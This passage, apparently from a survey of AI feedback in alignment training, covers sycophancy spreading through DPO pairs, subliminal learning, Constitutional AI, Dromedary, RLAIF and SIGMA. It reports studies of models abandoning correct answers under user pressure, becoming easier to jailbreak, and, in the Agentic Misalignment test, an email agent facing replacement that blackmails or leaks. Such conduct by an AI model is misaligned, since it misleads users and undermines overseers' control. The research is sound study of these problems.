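OLMo 3 replaced the proprietary judge in only half of the Instruct model's preference data. OpenAI's models also had a large role before DPO. GPT-4.1 wrote new answers to replace those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the fine-tuning data, and agents built on GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini generated demonstrations of search tool use. The Think model's preference stage used no proprietary model, though GPT-4.1 had written test cases for its coding demonstrations.

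The Qwen teachers' licence allows this use, but their own training is much harder to examine. Ettinger and colleagues complain that researchers usually study reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose developers don't disclose the data used in pretraining or in midtraining, a later stage with more specialized text. That data might include a benchmark's questions, in which case even random rewards can appear to improve the model. The same secrecy means that a researcher who traces one of OLMo 3's habits to answers from Qwen3-32B can't find out whether Qwen3-32B learned it from people, web text or another company's model.

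The OLMo team tried to filter out some of the teachers' traits by removing demonstrations that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters, or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Such filters work on traits visible in individual answers.

### A test of giving in to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured one form of it in OLMo 3 by asking the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and challenging its correct answers to see whether it would switch to wrong ones.

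The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 of its models and checkpoints answered correctly at first, and 11 challenges to those answers, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Some appealed to a textbook, an expert or research, but none proposed a different answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these conversations in which the model abandoned its correct answer.

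For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the rate was 12% after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 33%.

The team then repeated the DPO stage with parts of the data. Judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21%. Size-ranked pairs alone gave 35% according to the paper's body and 38.1% according to its appendix. When the team swapped the labels, so that the student learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers to Qwen3-32B's, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

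Swapping the labels does not solve the problem, because the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Some of that drop is due to format, since 21% of its replies contained no readable choice, mostly because they exceeded the test's token limit.

The result also appeared in a second model, Tülu 3. Its original DPO stage, which used GPT-4o as the judge, had lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

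The size of the increase depends on how the user objects. When the challenge named a specific wrong option, the fine-tuned OLMo model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO made no real difference. The test only includes cases where the model was right, so it can't distinguish a model that stands by its answer for good reasons from one that rarely changes any answer, even when it should.

### Why the student can exceed its teacher

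Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time, much less than the student that learned to prefer its answers. Delta learning could explain this, because the student learns from the difference between the two teachers, and Qwen3-0.6B gave in only 0.6% of the time.

Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the chosen model writes answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the rejected model does. Given two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that the chosen model wrote the first and the rejected model the second, and not the other way round, are

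$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}.$$

A Bradley–Terry reward reproduces these odds exactly if it is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

DPO therefore rewards whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, even if the chosen model does it rarely. Qwen3-32B gave in about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the reward for giving in would be log 22.5, or about 3.1. Qwen3-32B stood firm 86.4% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 99.4%, so the reward for standing firm would be about −0.14.

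Blank and colleagues tested this by training students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs, with rates from the paper's appendix.

| Chosen model | Its rate | Rejected model | Its rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
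| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 0.6% |

The second and third rows support the ratio. Llama 3.1 8B gave in almost seven times as often as Qwen3 4B, but its student gave in less often than Qwen3 4B's student because the Llama models' rates were closer together.

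However, the larger Qwen3 and Llama models usually gave in more often, so the student might be learning some other tendency of larger models. Across the 16 students trained on such pairs, the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts predicts the rates slightly better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.82.

Two pairings help to separate these explanations because the larger model was less sycophantic in each, but their results conflict. Qwen3 14B gave in less often than Qwen3 4B, but learning to prefer the 14B model's answers doubled the student's rate of giving in, which suggests that size matters. With the OLMo 2 models, the student gave in more often when it learned to prefer the smaller, more sycophantic model. The experiments show convincingly that the choice of teachers changes this behaviour, but they don't establish that a teacher's own rate is the cause.

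Blank and colleagues tried six other preference-training methods, including SimPO, and all produced rates at least as high as DPO's. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. This fits the idea that the contrast with the rejected answers causes most of the increase.

### Why filtering failed

The training data contains almost nothing that resembles the behaviour. Of about 260,000 pairs, 4% are multi-turn, and in only 11 does the user correct a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both do what the user asked.

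The data doesn't appear to reward agreement in general. Blank and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected answers expressed agreement. Where only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so on its face the data trained the model to correct users.

The team also tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's activations. They measured how activations changed between the fine-tuned and DPO versions during the sycophancy test, then looked for pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar direction. Removing 60,000 of these pairs had little effect, although in earlier work removing 30,000 pairs found this way had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour.

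A second method picked the 25,000 size-ranked pairs whose chosen answers became most likely, relative to the rejected ones, when a prompt told the model to yield to social pressure. A student trained on them was at most 3 points more sycophantic than one trained on random pairs. The method did work on an older preference dataset built without the size rule.

The rate instead grew with the number of random size-ranked pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so reading individual examples or deleting the worst ones won't remove the effect. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers that are similarly sycophantic, or a pool of models and a judge. Using a pool and a judge only reduces the problem, since OLMo 3's judged pairs also raised the rate. The researchers tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on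 one kind of question.

### How this differs from subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described a similar effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

They found that this worked when teacher and student started from the same model, or a closely matched one, but not when they started from different models. A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the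 student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs respond differently to changes in its parameters, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small addition to its weights, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also usually needed the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) in training and testing. In one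 experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA results may not apply to those models.

The sycophancy in OLMo 3 spread under different conditions from subliminal learning. Qwen and Llama teachers changed an OLMo student, so the models didn't need to share a starting point. Blank and colleagues also trained all of the student's weights in their main experiments, and doing so eliminated subliminal learning in Nief and colleagues' tests. Subliminal learning comes from imitating one teacher, while the sycophancy depended mainly on a contrast between two.

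The training text also differed. Number sequences contain no references to cats, but ordinary answers could contain subtle signs of how readily a model defers to people, perhaps including some that neither a judge nor the activation method detected. A developer can avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher from another model family, but that wouldn't have protected OLMo 3.

### Many generators and safety

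According to the abstract of *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), answers from several models improve a student's general ability but make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. So if contrast between two fixed teachers spreads unwanted habits, using a larger pool of generators may not be safer.

They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. The pairs came from seven sources. GPT-4o then used a five-point scale to rate each trained model's answers to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The table gives the share of answers that received the most harmful rating.

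| How the pairs were built | Average of six students | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Answers from six models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's answer over the student's own | 55% | 33–69% |
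| Dataset's human-chosen answer over the student's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Using the student's own answers was safest for all six models. The pool of 11 models did better on average than the pool of six, so the results don't show that more generators are worse. The sharp increase comes in the last three rows, where one source always supplied the chosen answer and the student always supplied the rejected one. No reward model checked which answer in those pairs was safer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of having a reward model.

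The claim about ability is even weaker. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, each student's average score across five general benchmarks differs by at most two points between methods.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the safety results resembles Curci and colleagues' criticism of delta learning. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. The student could therefore satisfy the training objective by learning GPT-4o's style. Wang and colleagues looked for the cue responsible using the pairs with human-chosen answers. Matching the average lengths changed the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 49%, matching relevance scores changed it to 53%, and removing formatting marks raised it to 60%. None of these cues explains the problem by itself.

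The same team repeated the comparison with prompts from an Anthropic dataset, and the student's own answers again produced the safest models. Geng and colleagues' tests partly support this finding, since their best size-ranked pairs made the Tülu model much easier to jailbreak. OLMo 3 lost less safety than Tülu did. About a tenth of the prompts in its Instruct preference data came from safety datasets, and DPO raised its overall safety score from 89.5 to 89.9 at 7 billion parameters but lowered it from 92.1 to 88.9 at 32 billion.

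## Feedback from written principles: Constitutional AI and Dromedary

Training on size-ranked pairs made several students easier to jailbreak. Developers can ask for safer answers directly by writing down principles, which a rule based on model size doesn't let them do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had it apply them to its own answers. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm.

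### One request through Constitutional AI

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack.

1. A new prompt asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
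2. Another prompt asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advises against the hack and mentions possible legal trouble.
3. The model goes through four rounds of this, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
4. A pretrained model learns to give the revised answers directly, without seeing the critiques. Its training data also includes ordinary helpful answers, so that it stays useful.
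5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate judge, usually a base model, reads both along with a principle from a second list of 16. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
6. The judge's choices train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning.

Researchers call the last two steps reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

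The judge gives a probability for each answer as well as a choice. If $q$ is its probability that answer A is better, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A judge that is 60% sure therefore trains the reward model towards a gap of 0.41, and one that is 99% sure trains it towards a gap of 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than plain choices. But when the judge reasoned step by step first, it usually chose one answer firmly, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.41. Without the clamp, the finished models gave more extreme responses.

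Constitutional AI used AI labels only for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the model that produced the first answers and revisions had learned from human comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting of a base model could also remove the need for human helpfulness labels, but left this to future work.

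### What Anthropic found

Crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons among 24 versions of Anthropic's models. They found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness.

The two kinds of label expressed different standards, so this result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do. Anthropic had told the earlier labellers to choose the more harmless answer, so they often rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, it told crowdworkers to choose between equally harmless answers by preferring those that explained their objections. The human-feedback model was therefore tested against instructions its labellers had never received. Still, the episode illustrates an advantage of principles. A developer can rewrite one in a minute, but changing the standard behind tens of thousands of human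 labels means collecting them again.

Bai and colleagues needed this flexibility because too much training made the models overly harsh or led them to tell users who had asked harmful questions that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses, and thought the results improved.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were usually still less harmful. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the conversation hadn't mentioned children. The final revision still suggested food banks but no longer said that theft is illegal. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made little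 difference to harmlessness.

Anthropic didn't release these models, so outsiders can try the method on other models but can't repeat the original comparison.

### Dromedary

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used written principles to turn LLaMA-65B, a base model that had received no human feedback, into an assistant called Dromedary.

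The Dromedary researchers first expanded 195 seed prompts into about 367,000 requests. Of these seeds, 175 came from Self-Instruct. The other 20 described types of questions that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or those that need legal expertise.

The base model then answered the requests with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. Before answering, the assistant writes "internal thoughts", in which it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks three relevant rules, on being helpful, being candid and having dated knowledge. In Constitutional AI, the developers' program picks a principle and the model revises a finished answer, whereas here the model picks the principles before it writes the answer.

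The next step, which Sun and colleagues call principle engraving, removes the need for this long prompt. They deleted the principles, examples and internal thoughts from the data and fine-tuned the original base model on the remaining 258,878 requests and answers. Write $c$ for the deleted prompt, $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

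which is lowest when $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid c,x)$. The trained model then answers without the principles as the base model would have answered with them. Researchers call this context distillation. It freed about 1,800 tokens of the prompt, and the trained model also did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model did with the prompt.

Its answers were too short, though, perhaps partly because the long prompt had led the team to limit training answers to 256 tokens. Finally, they prompted the model to write longer answers and trained LLaMA-65B again on 358,777 of them.

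The table shows results on the same test of helpful, honest and harmless choices that ALMoST took, in percentages.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 71 | 83 | 72 | 77 |
| Alpaca-65B, the team's reproduction | 76 | 85 | 72 | 79 |
| Dromedary before the last step | 91 | 86 | 74 | 85 |
| Dromedary, final version | 91 | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| ChatGPT | 95 | 85 | 80 | 87 |

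Nearly all the improvement is in harmlessness, where ALMoST was weakest. The two projects aren't directly comparable, because Dromedary's base model was much larger and already scored higher than ALMoST did. But Dromedary's gain of 20 points over its base model is about 12 questions out of 58, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Dromedary did worse when it wrote the answers itself. On TruthfulQA, 72% of its written answers were truthful, compared with 57% for the base model and 84% for the much smaller Vicuna-13B. Sun and colleagues also report 69% on the multiple-choice version, higher than GPT-4's score, but they scored Dromedary with a modified method and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI. GPT-4 rated Dromedary's answers above those of Alpaca and text-davinci-003, but not above those of Vicuna or ChatGPT. The team ran no human evaluation and didn't test which of the 16 principles mattered.

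Sun and colleagues say their method used fewer than 300 lines of human input, more than ALMoST's seed but much less than InstructGPT's. They also describe the method as independent of aligned models like ChatGPT, which is broadly fair, with small exceptions. They took some inspiration for the principles from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and used 910 modified examples from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary its identity. Their handwritten answer about the president also opens with ChatGPT's usual phrase, "As an AI language model", and says the assistant's knowledge ends in September 2021, then ChatGPT's cutoff date.

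### A reward model that reads principles, and pairs from opposite prompts

Engraved principles are hard to change because adding a new one requires generating new answers and training again. The same team's *SALMON* (2023) instead puts the principles in the reward model's input. The score $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,P)$, where $P$ is a set of written principles, so a developer can edit $P$ and get different scores from the same reward model.

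The team used this to make models more helpful, honest or harmless, and to reduce unnecessary refusals. Their assistant, Dromedary-2, used 31 principles and six examples, and they report that it beat several systems trained with RLHF. They also claim that editing principles gives "full control" over the reward model's preferences. That claim is too strong, because a reward model can misapply a principle just as an assistant can.

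In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) use principles without a judge. They ask one model the same question twice, once with a prompt that encourages it to follow a principle and once with a prompt that encourages it to break that principle. As in ALMoST, the label depends on how the answers were generated, so the answer to the principle-following prompt is marked as preferred without anyone reading either. For the moon landing, one prompt might ask for an explanation that a child can follow and the other for one that a child can't.

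A simple model shows why opposite prompts help. Suppose the quality of answers varies around each prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the positive prompt raises the average by $d$. If the two answers vary independently and normally, the positive one is better with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. That's 50% when the prompts make no difference, 76% when $d=1$ and 92% when $d=2$. In ordinary RLAIF both answers come from the same prompt, so they may be of nearly equal quality and a judge has to find the small difference between them.

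Yang and colleagues report that RLCD beat RLAIF and context distillation on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters generating the pairs. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the positive answer isn't always better, because a model can misunderstand its prompt and its output is partly random, so it proposes having the model score the answers as well. Even with stronger contrasts, a student can learn to recognize length or rudeness if the negative prompt also makes answers shorter or ruder. Curci and colleagues found the same weakness in size-ranked pairs.

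### AI labels against human labels

Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both human and AI labels, so their results don't show whether AI labels can replace human ones on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where models had to summarize Reddit posts, hold helpful conversations and hold harmless conversations.

They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, using either existing human labels or labels from the largest version. They showed the AI labeller each pair of responses in both orders, as ALMoST's check did with GPT-4. People then ranked the trained models' responses. Each row of the table gives the share of comparisons won by the first model named.

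| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against fine-tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against fine-tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Feedback from a labeller of the student's size against fine-tuning only | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from that small labeller against fine-tuning only | 74% | 66% |

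AI and human feedback did about equally well, though AI feedback did better on harmlessness. People rated 88% of responses harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after fine-tuning alone. This is better evidence than Dromedary's wins, because people judged the results and the two models being compared were trained from the same starting model.

The fourth row is more surprising because the small labeller agreed with human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest version, yet its student did almost as well. A reward model trained on many pairs can average out some of the labeller's random mistakes, but not its consistent biases.

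For the last row, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the labeller's own probabilities,

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x),$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For helpful conversations, the labeller and the student started as exactly the same model, so no stronger model supplied the improvement.

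Lee and colleagues say that the best labeller's 78% agreement with human annotators compares well with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the summarization data. The comparison favours the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotators were confident. On the other two tasks, where they did not filter the pairs this way, its best prompts reached 69.1% and 72.1%.

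They estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At that ratio, the labour for Llama 2's comparisons, estimated earlier at $3.7 million, would cost less than $370,000. This figure is rough, because Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts and the price estimate dates from 2023. The developer also needs a capable model to produce the labels. Google used its own proprietary model, which it had already trained to follow instructions.

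The result may not hold for every kind of preference. On a fourth dataset, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement once the team corrected for length. Combining the two kinds of feedback didn't beat human feedback alone. Lee and colleagues also warn that training can amplify a labeller's biases, and recommend labels from trained human experts in fields such as medicine and law.

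### Fine-tuning on the judge's answers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that training a model to copy a strong judge's answers often works just as well as training it on the judge's feedback.

Many open projects fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then ran preference training with GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage improved the model, which looked like evidence for AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues suspected that it helped because the judge was a stronger model than the teacher, so they compared this pipeline with only fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same requests.

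They tested several families of base models. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could raise the win rate against text-davinci-003 by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on the judge's own answers matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model. When the judge was also the teacher, adding the feedback stage helped little or not at all.

One explanation follows from the equation behind DPO, in which preference training reweights answers the student can already produce. Suppose a student writes an answer as good as GPT-4's once in a million attempts, and this answer scores one point higher than its usual ones. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal training multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the student still produces it only about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on that answer can teach it directly. In a simulation with 100 possible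 answers, Sharma and colleagues found that copying a good teacher beat preference training on a weak student's samples. The simulation doesn't quite match their experiments, where one answer in each pair came from the teacher.

The base model mattered too, and better pairs couldn't make up for one that learned little from feedback. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 47.6% on pairs that included Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's.

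GPT-4 or Claude judged all the comparisons behind these win rates, and a judge may favour text like its own, which would help the students trained to copy it. But the preference-trained students learned from the same judge with the same instructions, which should have given them an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues' criticism is convincing for pipelines with a strong proprietary judge. The judge can write the demonstrations itself, which may also be cheaper, because judging means reading two full answers. The criticism applies much less to a model that learns from its own feedback, as in Lee and colleagues' last experiment, because there is no better teacher to copy. Their main experiment falls between the two cases. They could have fine-tuned the smallest PaLM 2 on the largest one's answers, but they didn't report that comparison.

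Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People judge answers more easily than they write them, so their comparisons may contain information that their demonstrations lack.

### Model specifications in 2025 and 2026

The lists of 16 principles have since grown into long documents that describe how a model should behave and why. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data, including relevant conversations, responses that fit the document, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic hasn't released this data, so outsiders can't measure how much of Claude's behaviour comes from it.

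OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a safety specification before answering. The model first generates reasoning and answers with the specification in its prompt, then learns to reproduce both without the specification. Reinforcement learning follows this fine-tuning step, which resembles Dromedary's principle engraving except that OpenAI keeps the reasoning, while Sun and colleagues deleted the internal thoughts.

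Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, went further by having one model create the requests, grading criteria and rewards for its own training. The team, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, used Qwen 3.6-27B. Their specification, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, has chapters on being safe, ethical and helpful.

The model built 7,137 pairs of dilemmas from a short list of domains and possible failures. The two dilemmas in a pair differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission for an action, so a model can't do well on both by always refusing. The model also wrote a rubric for each dilemma, a list of criteria for a good response. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The same model then checked that each rubric was consistent with the specification and that the task wasn't too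 easy.

During reinforcement learning, the model graded its responses against both the rubric and the specification, and the reward was the product of the two grades. A response that met four of five criteria and followed seven of eight sections would earn 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.7. For fine-tuning, the model wrote 16 responses to each dilemma with the specification in view, and the team kept the best one that followed every section.

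| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

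The two columns on the right show separate runs from the same starting model. AgentHarm gives a model tools and tasks to carry out. Agentic Misalignment measures how often an email agent that is about to be replaced blackmails someone, leaks information or lets someone die. The transfer to these tests is impressive because the training data contained only single exchanges in which someone describes a dilemma.

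However, much of the largest gain doesn't depend on SIGMA's elaborate tasks. Zhang and colleagues also built a simpler version of deliberative alignment, using requests that the same model wrote without the specification. Fine-tuning on this data cut the Agentic Misalignment rate from 79.1% to 11.6%, which is about 90% of SIGMA's improvement. The result on InstrumentalEval, which measures signs of power-seeking, is also hard to interpret. The untrained model's score fell to 17.1 when the team turned off its reasoning, because it then refused more often.

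The rubrics did contribute. When the specification grade was the only reward, the AgentHarm score for harmful tasks rose to 26.7, worse than before training. Turning off reasoning after fine-tuning also raised the Agentic Misalignment rate from 3.8% to 38.4%. Fine-tuning modestly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, with GPQA falling from 85.2 to 82.0 and MMLU-Pro from 86.8 to 84.7.

Zhang and colleagues' results give some independent support for OpenAI's approach, although the team left out its filtering step. They also tested Constitutional AI's critique and revision stage, which did worse than SIGMA, but they didn't test its AI-labelled comparisons. SIGMA's results come from the team that built it and cover only one model. That model, Qwen 3.6-27B, had already been through alignment training, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could supervise itself from a specification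 alone.

### Whose values

People still have to write the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and Sun and colleagues brainstormed their 16. Both teams say a wider group should revise such lists.

Written principles at least make the choice of standard visible, so critics can object to a specific sentence much more easily than to a pattern in 100,000 preference labels. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* contrasts such principles with human preference data, which leaves the standard implicit and may contain biases and contradictions.

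Small changes to a specification can matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues removed the chapter on helpfulness from theirs, misalignment fell further, but the model's score on harmless AgentHarm tasks dropped from 76.6 before training to 66.8. Keeping only the section titles made the specification less effective. People who write a specification are therefore deciding, whether or not they say so, how much usefulness to give up for safety.

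The principles also need interpretation. No list of 16 principles defines a wise or ethical person, so the judge has to rely on associations from its training text and, in many later projects, from earlier alignment. This interpretation can go wrong. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", Dromedary gave three survey results about Americans' opinions of Asians instead of rejecting the premise. The answer arguably followed its principles of reciting relevant knowledge and giving balanced perspectives. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method amplifies the model's interpretation of its specification, including any flawed or narrow values in the text.

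Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, tried to involve more people in writing the constitution. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on a constitution built from the results. Roughly half of that constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own.

This vote is a better basis for a public assistant than a list that a few researchers brainstormed, but it covered only one country, and the researchers still had to merge the proposals and turn them into training instructions. The participants also didn't vote on how the model should apply each principle to particular cases. Two people can both vote for "be respectful" and disagree about whether a blunt answer breaks it, and the judge model's output determines which interpretation is used in training.

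## Labels from the model's own judgment: self-rewarding models and Internal Coherence Maximization

In one of Google's RLAIF experiments, a model improved by learning from scores given by a copy of itself. The copy stayed fixed, so its judgment couldn't improve as the model did. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed that limit by training a single model both to answer requests and to score its own answers, then repeating the process with the improved model.

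### One model as student and judge

The team, from Meta and New York University, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on two sets of human data: 3,200 demonstrations by OpenAssistant's volunteers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the team had a fine-tuned model score answers that the volunteers had already ranked, then kept the evaluations that agreed with the volunteers' order.

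Each round of self-training then had four steps.

1. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's aligned model, writes new requests by the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the team takes the average.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

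The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The table shows how often the model's scores ranked two answers in the same order as people did, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate | Average answer length (iteration 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65.1% | not reported | not reported |
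| Iteration 1: demonstrations and judging examples | 78.7% | 9.94% | 1.00 |
| Iteration 2: one round of self-training | 80.4% | 15.38% | 1.42 |
| Iteration 3: two rounds of self-training | 81.7% | 20.44% | 2.34 |

In early 2024, a win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. These models are long out of date, so the trend across rounds is now the more interesting result. The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the judge. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because people may also prefer longer answers.

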